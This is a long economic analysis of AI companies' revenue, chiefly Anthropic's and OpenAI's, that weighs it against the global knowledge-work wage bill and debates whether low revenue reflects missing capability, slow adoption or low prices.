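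Sacra attributes 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the latest twelve months to customers who spent at least $100,000. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, or roughly $230 each. A cautious estimate of business spending would count only the 74%, but the 40 million surely include some small firms and self-employed professionals.

OpenAI also introduced advertising on ChatGPT in 2026. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so this income belongs with media revenue rather than with payments for work, even when the user is at work.

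Large technology companies present the opposite problem, because they can earn money from AI without reporting it as AI revenue. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the monthly price from $30 to $35. Counting the whole $35 as AI revenue would be too much. Counting only the extra $5 would be too little if some customers would have left without the assistant, and too much if they would have accepted the increase without it. The same difficulty applies when Google adds AI answers to a search page that earns money from advertisements, or Microsoft adds AI to software that its customers already subscribe to. When engineers at either company use its own models at work, that use generates no revenue.

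### Whether prices cover costs

A common doubt about AI revenue is that companies may be selling below cost. Whether they are depends on which costs are counted. Companies need computing power each time they serve a customer, but they also spend heavily on training a model before its first sale. A company can earn a good profit on every answer it sells and still lose money because it is training the next model.

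Three measures that people use to judge this include different costs. The table applies them to Anthropic in 2026.

| Measure | Costs it includes | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of revenue | Compute and infrastructure | 48% | about 59% |
| Adjusted operating margin | Operating costs, except share-based pay and non-cash donations | 19% | 15% |
| Operating margin | All operating costs | 8% | −3% |

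Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, would answer the question about subsidies most directly. The compute figures give a rough lower limit for it. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were about $10 billion in the third quarter, against revenue of $17.0 billion. Even if the company had used all that computing power to serve customers, 41% of revenue would have remained. Subtracting the cloud platforms' cut, 6% to 10% of revenue, leaves 31% to 35%. Support staff and payment fees would take a little more, but the true margin would be higher if some of the computing power went to training.

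So customers on average paid more than it cost to serve them. Some heavy users could still cost Anthropic more than they pay for their subscriptions. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives revenue of 2.08 dollars per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, but only 0.69 in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the same method could not have ruled out a subsidy then.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter is weak evidence of underpricing. The loss includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also reflects $5.0 billion spent on short-term computing contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. The adjusted margin also excludes share-based pay, which overstates the company's profitability because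 its engineers would presumably want more cash if they received no shares.

The net loss is even less useful for judging prices. Anthropic lost $104 billion in nine months, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are debts that turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the shares it owes become more valuable, and it must record the increase as a loss.

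Even if an AI company's prices cover its costs today, they may not do so next year. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, falls due in the year to September 2027. That is more than the $67.8 billion the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Competition may also be pushing prices down. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

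OpenAI's position looks worse. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives an adjusted operating margin of −109% for the third quarter, so the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. That spending includes training new models and serving the around 1.1 billion weekly ChatGPT users who pay nothing, so the margin doesn't show whether paying customers cover the cost of serving them.

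A subsidy weakens an argument about capability less than one about profits. A firm that pays $1 for an answer that costs $2 to produce still thinks the answer is worth at least $1. Revenue is therefore a lower limit on what buyers think the service is worth, provided they are spending their own money and not a start-up investor's. But the subsidy increases the amount of AI work they buy. If the firm buys 100 answers at $1 but would buy only 30 at $2, charging the full cost would reduce revenue from $100 to $60 and the work done by 70%.

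### Checking a revenue figure

Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. This total is a reasonable starting point for comparisons, though OpenAI's net booking makes it somewhat too low as a measure of what customers spent. Before using this or any other revenue figure:

1. Find the dates. Use booked revenue for a past year and the latest quarter times four for the current rate, and choose a wage bill from the same period.
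2. Find out who supplied the number. Prefer filed accounts to leaks, and treat several reports of one investor call as one source.
3. Check how the company books sales through partners. Use gross revenue for what buyers spend and net revenue for what the seller keeps.
4. Before adding companies together, subtract what they pay one another.
5. Separate business customers from consumers and advertisers, and find out how much the largest few buyers spend.
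6. Keep only revenue from the work in question.
7. Compare revenue with the cost of serving customers. For any profit or loss, find out whether it includes training, share-based pay and accounting charges.

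## Comparing AI revenue with the wage bill

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is about 0.5% of what the world pays knowledge workers, using the middle estimate of $20 trillion a year for those wages. Dwarkesh Patel thinks such a gap shows that AI models cannot yet do what knowledge workers do. His critics think much of the gap exists because firms are slow to use what the models can already do.

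### Patel's argument

Some people blame the low use of AI outside programming on the time that any new technology takes to spread. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls that explanation "cope". His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. Firms would find it easier to take on an AI system as capable as those workers than to hire a person.
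3. Firms hire people all the time, so they would soon spend trillions of dollars a year on such a system.
4. They spend far less than that on AI.
5. Therefore, today's models are not as capable as human knowledge workers.

There is little reason to doubt the first and fourth premises. The third depends on a human-level system costing a large share of a worker's wage, but competition between sellers could push the price much lower. Most of the dispute is about the second premise and the word "soon" in the third.

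To support the second premise, Patel points out that an AI system could read a company's entire message history and files within minutes, and learn whatever the company's other AI workers had already learned. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones. A firm may need months to discover that a new analyst is bad at the job, but it could test one copy of a model and then deploy a hundred identical copies.

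Patel also thinks the models lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But every lab prepares its slides differently, and her day contains many other small tasks that depend on local knowledge. A person picks up these tasks while working, whereas building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved.

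Patel defines AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. Low revenue is reasonable evidence that no model meets this standard, but few people in the debate claim that one does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea when Patel (2026) interviewed him in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel's essay makes the more controversial claim that the models are "nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers". His evidence that they fall so far short is the size of the gap between AI revenue and the wage bill.

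### Four orders of magnitude

Patel wrote that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", meaning it would have to grow 10,000-fold to match knowledge workers' pay. The gap was much smaller. You and Bye estimated the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026, a month after the essay appeared, and at $105 billion by August. The table shows how many times larger the wage bill was, using the range of estimates and Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion.

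| Yearly value of knowledge work | Ratio at the start of 2026 | Ratio in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 trillion (Anthropic's figure) | 1,300 | 380 |
| $30 trillion | 1,000 | 290 |
| $20 trillion | 670 | 190 |
| $10 trillion | 330 | 95 |

So the gap was about three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and between two and three by August. For a gap of four orders, knowledge workers would have had to earn $300 trillion, about two and a half times world output. Even a ratio of about 3,200, the smallest that rounds to four orders, would require pay of $95 trillion, which is more than the roughly $62 trillion that all the world's workers earn together.

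Patel may have been referring to a single company's revenue. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, and $40 trillion is about 8,700 times that. But it is strange to compare one company's revenue with the wages of all knowledge workers, because the gap would widen whenever customers switched to a competitor. The figure may also have been out of date. The two companies' combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, about a ten-thousandth of $20 trillion.

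The fourth premise still holds with the corrected number, since $30 billion is far short of trillions, but "nowhere near" is harder to defend. On the middle estimate, the ratio of the wage bill to AI revenue fell from 670 to 190 in about eight months. It fell partly because the models improved and partly because more people used them, so the ratio doesn't depend only on how far the models are from human level.

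A single ratio also hides large differences between occupations. Suppose half of the $105 billion came from programming. The world's software developers earn roughly $0.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion, or 17 to 27 times that half. Pay for all other knowledge work is about $19 trillion, or around 360 times the other half. The 50% share is an assumption, but Patel also treats coding as the exception to his complaint.

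The total wage bill is too high a benchmark for a system that only matches a typical worker. Patel makes the related point that a few exceptional people contribute much of the value in knowledge work, while the AI models available at any one time are all about equally capable. Suppose an office has nine analysts who earn $60,000 each and one who earns $460,000. A system as good as the nine could compete for only $540,000 of the $1 million payroll, even though it would be at human level for nine of the ten jobs.

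### Skilled immigrants

Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, to argue that human-level AI would spread quickly. Byrnes asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

*Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) compares AGI to skilled immigrants instead of making the usual comparison to new technologies. A firm that buys a new machine needs people who know how to use it. A skilled immigrant needs much less from an employer, because she can work out what the job involves, ask questions and adapt to the firm's habits. She can also start a business if nobody hires her. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do all this on its own, including founding and running companies and learning new skills. Replying to a reader, Byrnes also compares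 AGIs to a growing human population, which produces more of almost everything and also demands more. On this view, AGIs would not have to wait for existing firms to create vacancies.

Byrnes has chosen the immigrants who fit in most easily. *On Immigration and Native Entrepreneurship*, by Duleep, Jaeger and McHenry, considers immigrants whose skills do not transfer immediately to their new country. Their old skills earn them little there, so they have less to lose by retraining and are more willing to invest in new skills. Byrnes's "immediately" is therefore an exaggeration for many immigrants, but in a way this helps Patel. These immigrants eventually get good jobs by learning after they arrive, and he thinks the models lack that ability.

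A more serious difference is that the immigrant arrives in an economy built for people. Employers can use existing contracts, references, payroll systems and courts to deal with her. If she is an engineer, she can get a licence and sign off on a bridge design. An equally good AI system would need someone else to sign, and the firm's insurer might object. Employers also know from experience roughly what to expect from a new human colleague, but few have managed an AI system.

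How easily an economy can absorb new workers also depends on how many arrive. An economy that takes in 100,000 skilled immigrants a year can fit them into existing teams. AI equivalent to 100 million such workers would have to find customers, managers and work worth doing, even if each copy was an excellent employee. The comparison with immigrants therefore gives good reason to expect that the first human-level systems would find jobs within weeks. It gives less reason to expect trillions of dollars of spending on AI, because that requires a large part of the economy to change at once.

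### Electric motors and other slow technologies

The standard example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) describes how it happened. A late-nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, managers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained very little. Factories did not make good use of electric motors until about thirty years later, when a new generation of designers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work and run each at its best speed.

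Arena Magazine gives similar examples of other inventions. The tractor appeared in 1892, but by 1920 only 4% of American farms had one. Between 1973 and 1995, when firms were buying computers, American output per hour outside farming grew about 1.4% a year, down from 2.8% in the post-war boom. Plants that used computers most intensively gained early, but there were too few to affect the national figures.

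Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve because measured productivity, plotted over time, dips and then climbs like the letter J. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning the business around a new technology. Its sales fall by 10%, and so does its measured productivity, because statisticians mostly don't count the redesign as output. A few years later the new processes start to work, and measured productivity rises above its old level.

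The J-curve explains missing productivity better than missing AI revenue, because a firm pays for a technology when it adopts it, which should be before the gains appear. Still, if most of the early cost is staff time, the AI company receives little of that money. A bank might spend two years and $10 million preparing its records and rewriting its procedures before it starts sending millions of documents through a model.

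Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their claim that firms will adopt AI about as slowly as they adopted earlier technologies, and that each round of progress must wait until the previous one is widely used. If so, missing capability and slow diffusion are partly the same explanation, since models would lack abilities because too few people had used them in real work. Coding may be an exception, because developers can improve models' coding in the laboratory without waiting for much feedback from users.

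Patel and Byrnes have a good answer to the electrification example. Factory owners had to wait for people to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a system that could do all knowledge work could also do the redesigning. It could rewrite the bank's procedures, prepare its records and train its staff. It would still need permission, and boards and regulators take time to decide, but much of the thirty-year delay would disappear.

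This answer only works for a system that can do whole jobs. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company has ten tasks, and an AI system can do nine of them. To put the system in her place, the company has to split up the job, move the tenth task to someone else and check the handovers, much as the factory owners had to move their machines. If the system could do all ten, the company could give it the job right away. Spending might therefore stay low while the system went from five tasks to nine, then jump when it could do the tenth.

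The low revenue Patel cites would then be good evidence that AI has not reached human level across whole jobs, but poor evidence that it is nowhere near that level.

### Months or decades

Amodei's position lies between the two. He told Patel that AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example is Claude Code, which a developer can set up very easily. At a large company, the legal and security departments must approve it, senior managers must decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and someone must plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Start-ups and enthusiasts therefore adopt a new product many months before a large food company does. Amodei has a commercial reason to blame slow adoption on customers' procedures rather than on his product, but the steps he lists are normal for a large company.

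He applies the same reasoning to much stronger AI. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years, or possibly five, after the arrival of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center". During that time, anyone using Patel's test would wrongly conclude that human-level AI did not exist. The test would still detect it within a few years, but would be useless if the delay were as long as the tractor's.

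Patel accepted in the interview that diffusion would cause "a slight slowdown", then said he objected to people who claim that we would basically have AGI already if not for diffusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, regards this as a retreat to an entirely different claim, and he has a point. Someone can think both that current models fall well short of AGI and that most firms use only a small part of what those models can do.

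### Telling missing capability from slow adoption

Firms founded after the models appeared can help separate the two explanations, because they have no old software, job descriptions or habits to get rid of. In August 2026, spending on OpenAI and Anthropic was about 0.5% of knowledge workers' pay on the middle estimate. Suppose new firms spent 5%. If every firm spent the same share, revenue would rise tenfold, to about $1 trillion. Slow adoption would then account for a factor of 10 in the gap of 190, and missing capability and low prices would account for the remaining factor of 19. If new firms spent 1%, slow adoption would account for a factor of two.

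The comparison has to be between new and old firms that do the same work, such as law firms. Start-ups in general are a poor guide because so many of them write software, the work AI does best, and some pay for AI with investors' money. The evidence so far is thin. If start-ups adopt AI months earlier, as Amodei says, the effect is real but limited. For example, if early adopters' use grows ninefold a year, as Anthropic's run rate did in 2025, a firm six months behind them uses a third as much. Arena Magazine claimed in September 2025 that no organisation yet made full use of AI. If that was right, either the models weren't good enough to run such an organisation or nobody had worked out how to use them that way.

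AI companies' own use of their models is more informative, because these companies know how to use the models, get the best versions first and badly want to work faster. In February 2026, Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, yet he estimated that coding models sped up the work as a whole by only 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Slow procurement can't explain such a modest effect inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz finds the estimate too low to believe and puts his own speed-up at more than 500%, though he admits that a low number goes against Amodei's interests. If Amodei was about right, the models were the main limit, at least for AI research at that time.

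Patel offers himself as another example of a keen user who still hires people. He has spent years building tools with language models for text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He says the models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" and that he can't help them improve over time as he could a human employee. Mowshowitz suspects that Patel hasn't tried most of the available methods. He bets that if someone gave Claude as much attention over six months as a new video editor gets, and kept careful notes of what it should learn, it could do most of the editor's tasks, though still with supervision. Capability means what a system can do when used well, so if Mowshowitz won that bet, it would mean that much of the capability already existed. But a system that needs so much help doesn't fit Patel's second premise, which describes one that is easy to hire.

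Mowshowitz also considers what would happen if nobody ever released another frontier model. If missing capability fully explained low revenue, spending would level off soon after the freeze. He expects it to keep growing, and predicts that with ten years to adapt to existing systems, people would automate most of the tasks in today's white-collar computer work. You and Bye also think revenue would keep growing for a while after a freeze. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stopped, they think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That growth would reflect a lot of slow diffusion, but $1 trillion is only 5% of the middle wage bill.

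No such freeze has happened, but the release of a much better model is roughly the opposite experiment. If firms were simply slow to adopt AI, a new model would change spending little in its first few months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in late 2025, tens of thousands of programmers began saying over December that they could finally leave an AI agent to work alone on a substantial project. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic then nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. This supports Patel's belief that customers buy quickly once a model is good enough. However, these customers were programmers, who can install a new tool in minutes and see whether the code runs, so hospitals and banks may take longer.

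A shortage of computing power could also keep revenue low, even if the models are very capable and demand is high. Amodei explained that Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. If it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and received only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so it plans for less. A company with a human-level model might therefore lack the computing power to meet trillions of dollars of demand in the model's first year.

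In that case, the price of computing power should rise sharply. If a few chips could replace an employee who costs $100,000 a year, firms would bid up the rent for those chips to a large part of that salary. Wiblin reports that the rent for an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although rents for computing power usually fall by about 30% a year. That points to a shortage. But firms would presumably offer far more than an extra 50% for a full substitute for their staff, so the increase is more consistent with AI systems being useful tools than with their being unrecognised human-level workers.

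### When revenue defines AGI

Patel also thinks the missing revenue makes it reasonable to revise his definition of AGI. He writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that this Google model from late 2025 could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, and he says the lack of trillions in revenue "clearly reveals that my previous definition of AGI was too narrow".

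Patel was sensible to change his mind after his prediction failed. But the prediction assumed both that a system with certain abilities could do half of knowledge work and that firms would promptly pay for it to do so, and either belief could have been wrong. Patel blames only the first because he has already dismissed slow diffusion as cope. Someone who assumed that diffusion is slow could conclude from the same revenue that the abilities were sufficient and the firms were slow to adopt the system.

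If Patel expands his definition of AGI whenever a model meets it without earning trillions, then no model with low revenue can ever count as AGI. His original claim that the models aren't AGI because revenue is low becomes true by definition, and the revenue figures no longer provide independent evidence about the models. Similarly, if a doctor counts patients as cured only once they return to work, a patient's absence from work isn't separate evidence that the treatment failed.

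Patel can avoid circular reasoning by saying in advance what ability is missing and how to test for it without looking at sales. His definition of AGI as completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs does part of this. Researchers could give a model a sample of those jobs and see how many it can do, even if nobody was paying it to do them. Continual learning is an even more specific proposal for the missing ability, and researchers could test for it by comparing a model's work after six months in a job with its work in the first week, then doing the same for a new employee. Revenue would then be a useful check on whether customers had been waiting for that ability.

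### The forecast for 2030

Patel made a prediction that can serve as such a check. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and their models will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but the models won't have automated all knowledge work. He expects to say then that reaching trillions still requires some further ability, which he calls "X, Y, and Z".

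The essay's revenue prediction now looks cautious. The two leading companies reached a combined run rate of $105 billion within nine months of the essay. Their combined run rate grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, and it would reach $200 billion by the start of 2030 if it grew about 21% a year from August.

In July, Wiblin thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined revenue run rate of over $200 billion by the end of 2026, but they are unlikely to reach it by then. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, so Anthropic would need about $150 billion, more than twice its third-quarter rate.

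The growth so far counts more against Patel's explanation than against his forecast. Wiblin says that, as far as he can tell, developers had made no progress on continual learning when AI agents suddenly became useful. More data and computing power had made the models less likely to fail at any one step of a long task, and programmers then paid for work that the models could do without learning on the job. Patel's answer, in the February interview, was that a codebase already contains much of what a new programmer would have to learn, and few other jobs have such a complete written record. If he is right, revenue from other kinds of work should lag revenue from programming until the models can learn as employees do. Amodei thinks existing methods are enough for trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning, though he sees a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

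In 2026, Patel repeated to Amodei that diffusion is cope and pointed out that people earn "upwards of $50 trillion" in wages, this time counting all workers. In August he interviewed Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, about the supply side. The topics he listed included how $6 billion of investment in chip factories could enable more than $1 trillion of final revenue, and whether two AI companies would soon control most of the world's computing power. If revenue outside programming grows to the trillion-dollar scale while models still can't learn on the job, his account of what they lack will have been wrong. Slow diffusion will be a much weaker explanation if revenue stalls even in new firms that have every reason to use AI.

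## Why AI can do paid work and earn much less than the wage

AI revenue can also be small because AI is cheap. If a firm replaces $100 of labour with $1 of AI, the AI company earns $1, however good the work is. Patel and his critics argue mostly about ability and adoption, which don't explain the part of the gap between AI revenue and wages that comes from AI's low price.

### One number and two unknowns

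In the formula for revenue, R = W × u × a × p, multiplying u by a gives s, the share of the paid work that AI actually does. So for revenue that comes from replacing paid work,

R = W × s × p,

where W is still the wage bill and p the price as a fraction of the wage. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion, which is 0.26% of Anthropic's $40 trillion figure for knowledge work. They would earn that much if AI did 0.26% of the work at the full wage, but also if it did 26% of the work at a hundredth of the wage. The table adds the middle estimate of $20 trillion.

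| Price of AI work | Share of work done, if W is $40 trillion | Share of work done, if W is $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The full wage | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| A tenth of the wage | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| A hundredth of the wage | 26% | 53% |

Revenue determines only the product of s and p, so we need separate evidence about prices or the amount of work to choose between the rows.

The formula holds only for revenue that replaces paid work, and businesses also use AI for work they didn't pay for before. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of literature reviews that used to cost $2,000 and now cost $2. Suppose a firm that bought ten a year now runs 1,000, one before every project, so its yearly spending falls from $20,000 to $2,000. AI has taken over all of the old work at a thousandth of the price, and 99% of the spending is for reviews that nobody would have bought before. Someone who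 saw only the totals might conclude that AI had taken over a tenth of the work at the old price.

If $55 billion of the $105 billion came from private use and new work, only $50 billion would be left for the formula, and every share in the table would fall by about half. Unpaid use has the opposite effect, because some of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week without paying almost certainly use it for their jobs, which adds to s but not to R.

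At least some replacement is happening. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. This result doesn't show how much work that was or what it would have cost.

### What sets the price

A buyer will pay at most what a person would charge, minus the cost of checking and correcting the AI's work. A seller cannot go on charging less than it costs to run the model. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to review a contract, a model can do it for $2 of computing power, and checking the result takes $80 of a lawyer's time. Any price between $2 and $120 could work. For the same model's work, a single seller might charge close to $120, or 60% of the lawyer's fee, while competition from equally good sellers would push the price towards $2, or 1%.

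AI can cost much less than a person for the same work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts an hour of debugging at $50 to $100 for a person and $1 to $10 for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August 2025. The AI therefore costs between 1% and 20% as much as the person, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading labs can charge. In May 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much and scored eight points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A customer whose work doesn't need the more capable model has little reason to pay the higher price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts open models about four months behind the best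 closed ones, so a lab may be able to charge extra for a new ability only briefly.

AI work is cheap mainly because running a model costs much less than employing a person. Competition explains less of the low price. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its GPT models as gross margin, while Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If that is right, OpenAI could cut its prices by at most about half to compete with rivals before losing money on each sale.

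Checking an AI's work can cost the buyer more than the AI itself. In a16z crypto's *AI just gave you superpowers*, the economist Christian Catalini treats the split between automation and verification as central to the economics of AGI. Suppose an hour of human work costs $100, AI does the same work for $5, and checking it costs $60, so the buyer saves $35. If a better model cuts the cost of checking to $10, the buyer saves $85, but competition may keep the AI's price at $5. The AI company then gains from the improvement only if more people buy.

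Buyers also bear the risk of mistakes they fail to catch. SemiAnalysis thinks the strongest market evidence that AI work is good enough would be an insurer agreeing to cover it, ahead of a firm successfully defending it in court. It has found no examples of either.

A low price doesn't have to mean low revenue, because buyers may respond by ordering much more. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model in which output is

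Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The wage, again the value of the last unit of labour hired, is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b, which falls as L grows.

Suppose a is 0.6 and AI increases the supply of labour tenfold while capital and technology stay the same. The wage falls by 60%, but total pay for labour roughly quadruples because there is ten times as much of it. AI supplies nine-tenths of the labour, so it earns about 3.6 times the original wage bill.

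Barnett's model is about AI that can replace people in every task, including physical ones. Demand for one narrow service could run out much sooner, since a firm has a limited number of contracts to review. Still, anyone who attributes low revenue to low prices must also explain why buyers haven't ordered enough extra work to offset them. In the long run, Barnett expects the minimum price of labour to be set by the cost of the energy AI systems need, rather than by what a person needs to live.

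### Firms that gave up freelancers

Some of the most direct evidence about p comes from firms that bought AI while cutting back on freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied payment records from thousands of customers of Ramp, the expense management company where he works. He chose firms that were paying online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and compared those payments over time with the firms' payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

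A general shift towards AI could have produced this pattern even if no firm replaced freelancers with it. Stevens therefore grouped the firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT's release and compared how the groups changed. By the third quarter of 2025, the firms that had relied most on freelancers had cut that share by 15 percentage points more than the firms that had relied on them least. The share they spent on OpenAI and Anthropic had risen by 0.8 percentage points more.

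Stevens estimates that the most reliant group spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each $1 it cut from marketplace spending. He estimates $0.30 for the next group and thinks the true figure is probably between the two. The $0.03 estimate is not very precise. Stevens describes it as a 20- to 25-fold saving, but $0.03 per dollar would be a 33-fold saving, and dividing 15 by 0.8 gives about 19.

If all of the $105 billion replaced paid work at these prices, AI would be doing 0.9% to 8.8% of $40 trillion worth of work, or 1.8% to 18% of $20 trillion worth. The study narrows the range in the table, but for either total the highest estimate is still about ten times the lowest.

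The $0.03 figure is probably too low. Stevens couldn't count AI bought from Google or Microsoft, or the pay of engineers who build AI tools inside a firm. The most reliant firms also had significantly higher marketplace spending at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so part of the decline may have other causes. For example, a firm halfway through a large freelance project in spring 2022 would have counted as highly reliant, then cut its spending when the project ended.

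Payments to a marketplace are also higher than what freelancers earn. In *30x in 15 Months*, the blogger amkhal estimates that 60% to 80% of the money was labour income and the rest went to platform fees, overheads and contractors' margins. If labour income was 70% of the money, Stevens's two figures become about 4% and 43% of what the freelancers earned.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to other work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that online marketplaces cover a small part of the labour market and mostly offer short contracts for individuals. A firm can replace a freelance translation without changing anyone's job, but it is much harder to replace an employee who also trains colleagues and talks to clients. AI spending does not always replace labour, either. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026)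 found that the firms spending most heavily on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it.

Even with these doubts, Stevens's prices show how little revenue a lot of work could bring in. SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could substantially assist with or automate tasks that account for about $1.5 trillion in American labour costs. If AI did all of that work, it would earn $45 billion a year at Stevens's lower price and $450 billion at the higher one. The lower sum is less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning worldwide in August. SemiAnalysis doesn't claim that AI has taken over this work, and most of its evidence is of AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

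### Who gets the value

Value capture is the share of a product's value that its seller receives as revenue. Consumer surplus is the difference between what the product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. If a firm pays $0.03 for work that is worth $1 to it, value capture is 3% and the surplus is $0.97, before subtracting the cost of checking the work.

Innovators have usually kept little of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that they captured about 2% of the social value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

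Nordhaus's 2% covers only profits above the normal return on investment, so it can't be used as p, which determines revenue. An AI company could receive 10% of the value it created, spend most of that on computing power and staff, and still fit his estimate. His figure does make it less surprising that a valuable technology could leave its developers with modest profits.

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates that generative AI gave American consumers a surplus of $97 billion in 2024, based on asking people how much money they would want in return for giving it up for a month. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of only about $6.5 billion at the end of that year, including sales to businesses and customers abroad. The comparison is rough because the surplus also covers other companies' products. It is also poor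 evidence about paid work, since many people would miss a chatbot that they use only for advice or entertainment.

### Output that national accounts miss

If AI does a lot of work for little money, its earnings understate how much it does, and official statistics on economic output can miss the work too.

SemiAnalysis gives the example of a firm that buys a personnel service for $10,000. If an AI provider takes over at the same price, the national accounts still record $10,000 of output. SemiAnalysis calculates that GDP falls by $9,990 if the firm instead does the same work itself with $10 of tokens.

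That calculation is wrong for most services that firms buy, because GDP counts only final products. Suppose a furniture maker sells $100,000 of chairs to households and spends $10,000 on the personnel service. When it switches to $10 of tokens, it still sells $100,000 of chairs, so GDP stays at $100,000. The furniture maker's profit rises by $9,990 and the service provider loses $10,000 of sales. Statistics for the personnel industry would show a decline, and the AI's work would appear only as $10 of revenue in another industry.

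SemiAnalysis's argument works better when the buyer is a household. In its example, the price of a basic will falls from $400 to $150 over about thirty years, and then to $0.50 with AI. The household can spend the $149.50 it saves on something else, so total spending doesn't have to fall. But statisticians have no count of wills or other legal services, so they estimate the quantity by dividing spending on lawyers by an index of lawyers' prices.

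Suppose households in a town spent $1 million on lawyers, and AI takes over the simplest $200,000 of the work. The lawyers keep the harder cases, so their average fee rises by 5%. Adjusting the remaining $800,000 for that increase gives about $762,000, so the statistics show a 24% fall in legal services even though households have as many legal documents as before. Weak growth in a service industry is therefore poor evidence that AI is doing little there.

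### When computing power is scarce

Prices can fall to cost only if sellers can supply as much as buyers want. When computing power is short, buyers bid the price up instead.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce by assuming Kimi K2.6 ran on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025. The estimate ranged from 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests to 500 million for the very long requests common in programming. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Demand from long programming tasks could therefore exceed supply, although both estimates are very uncertain.

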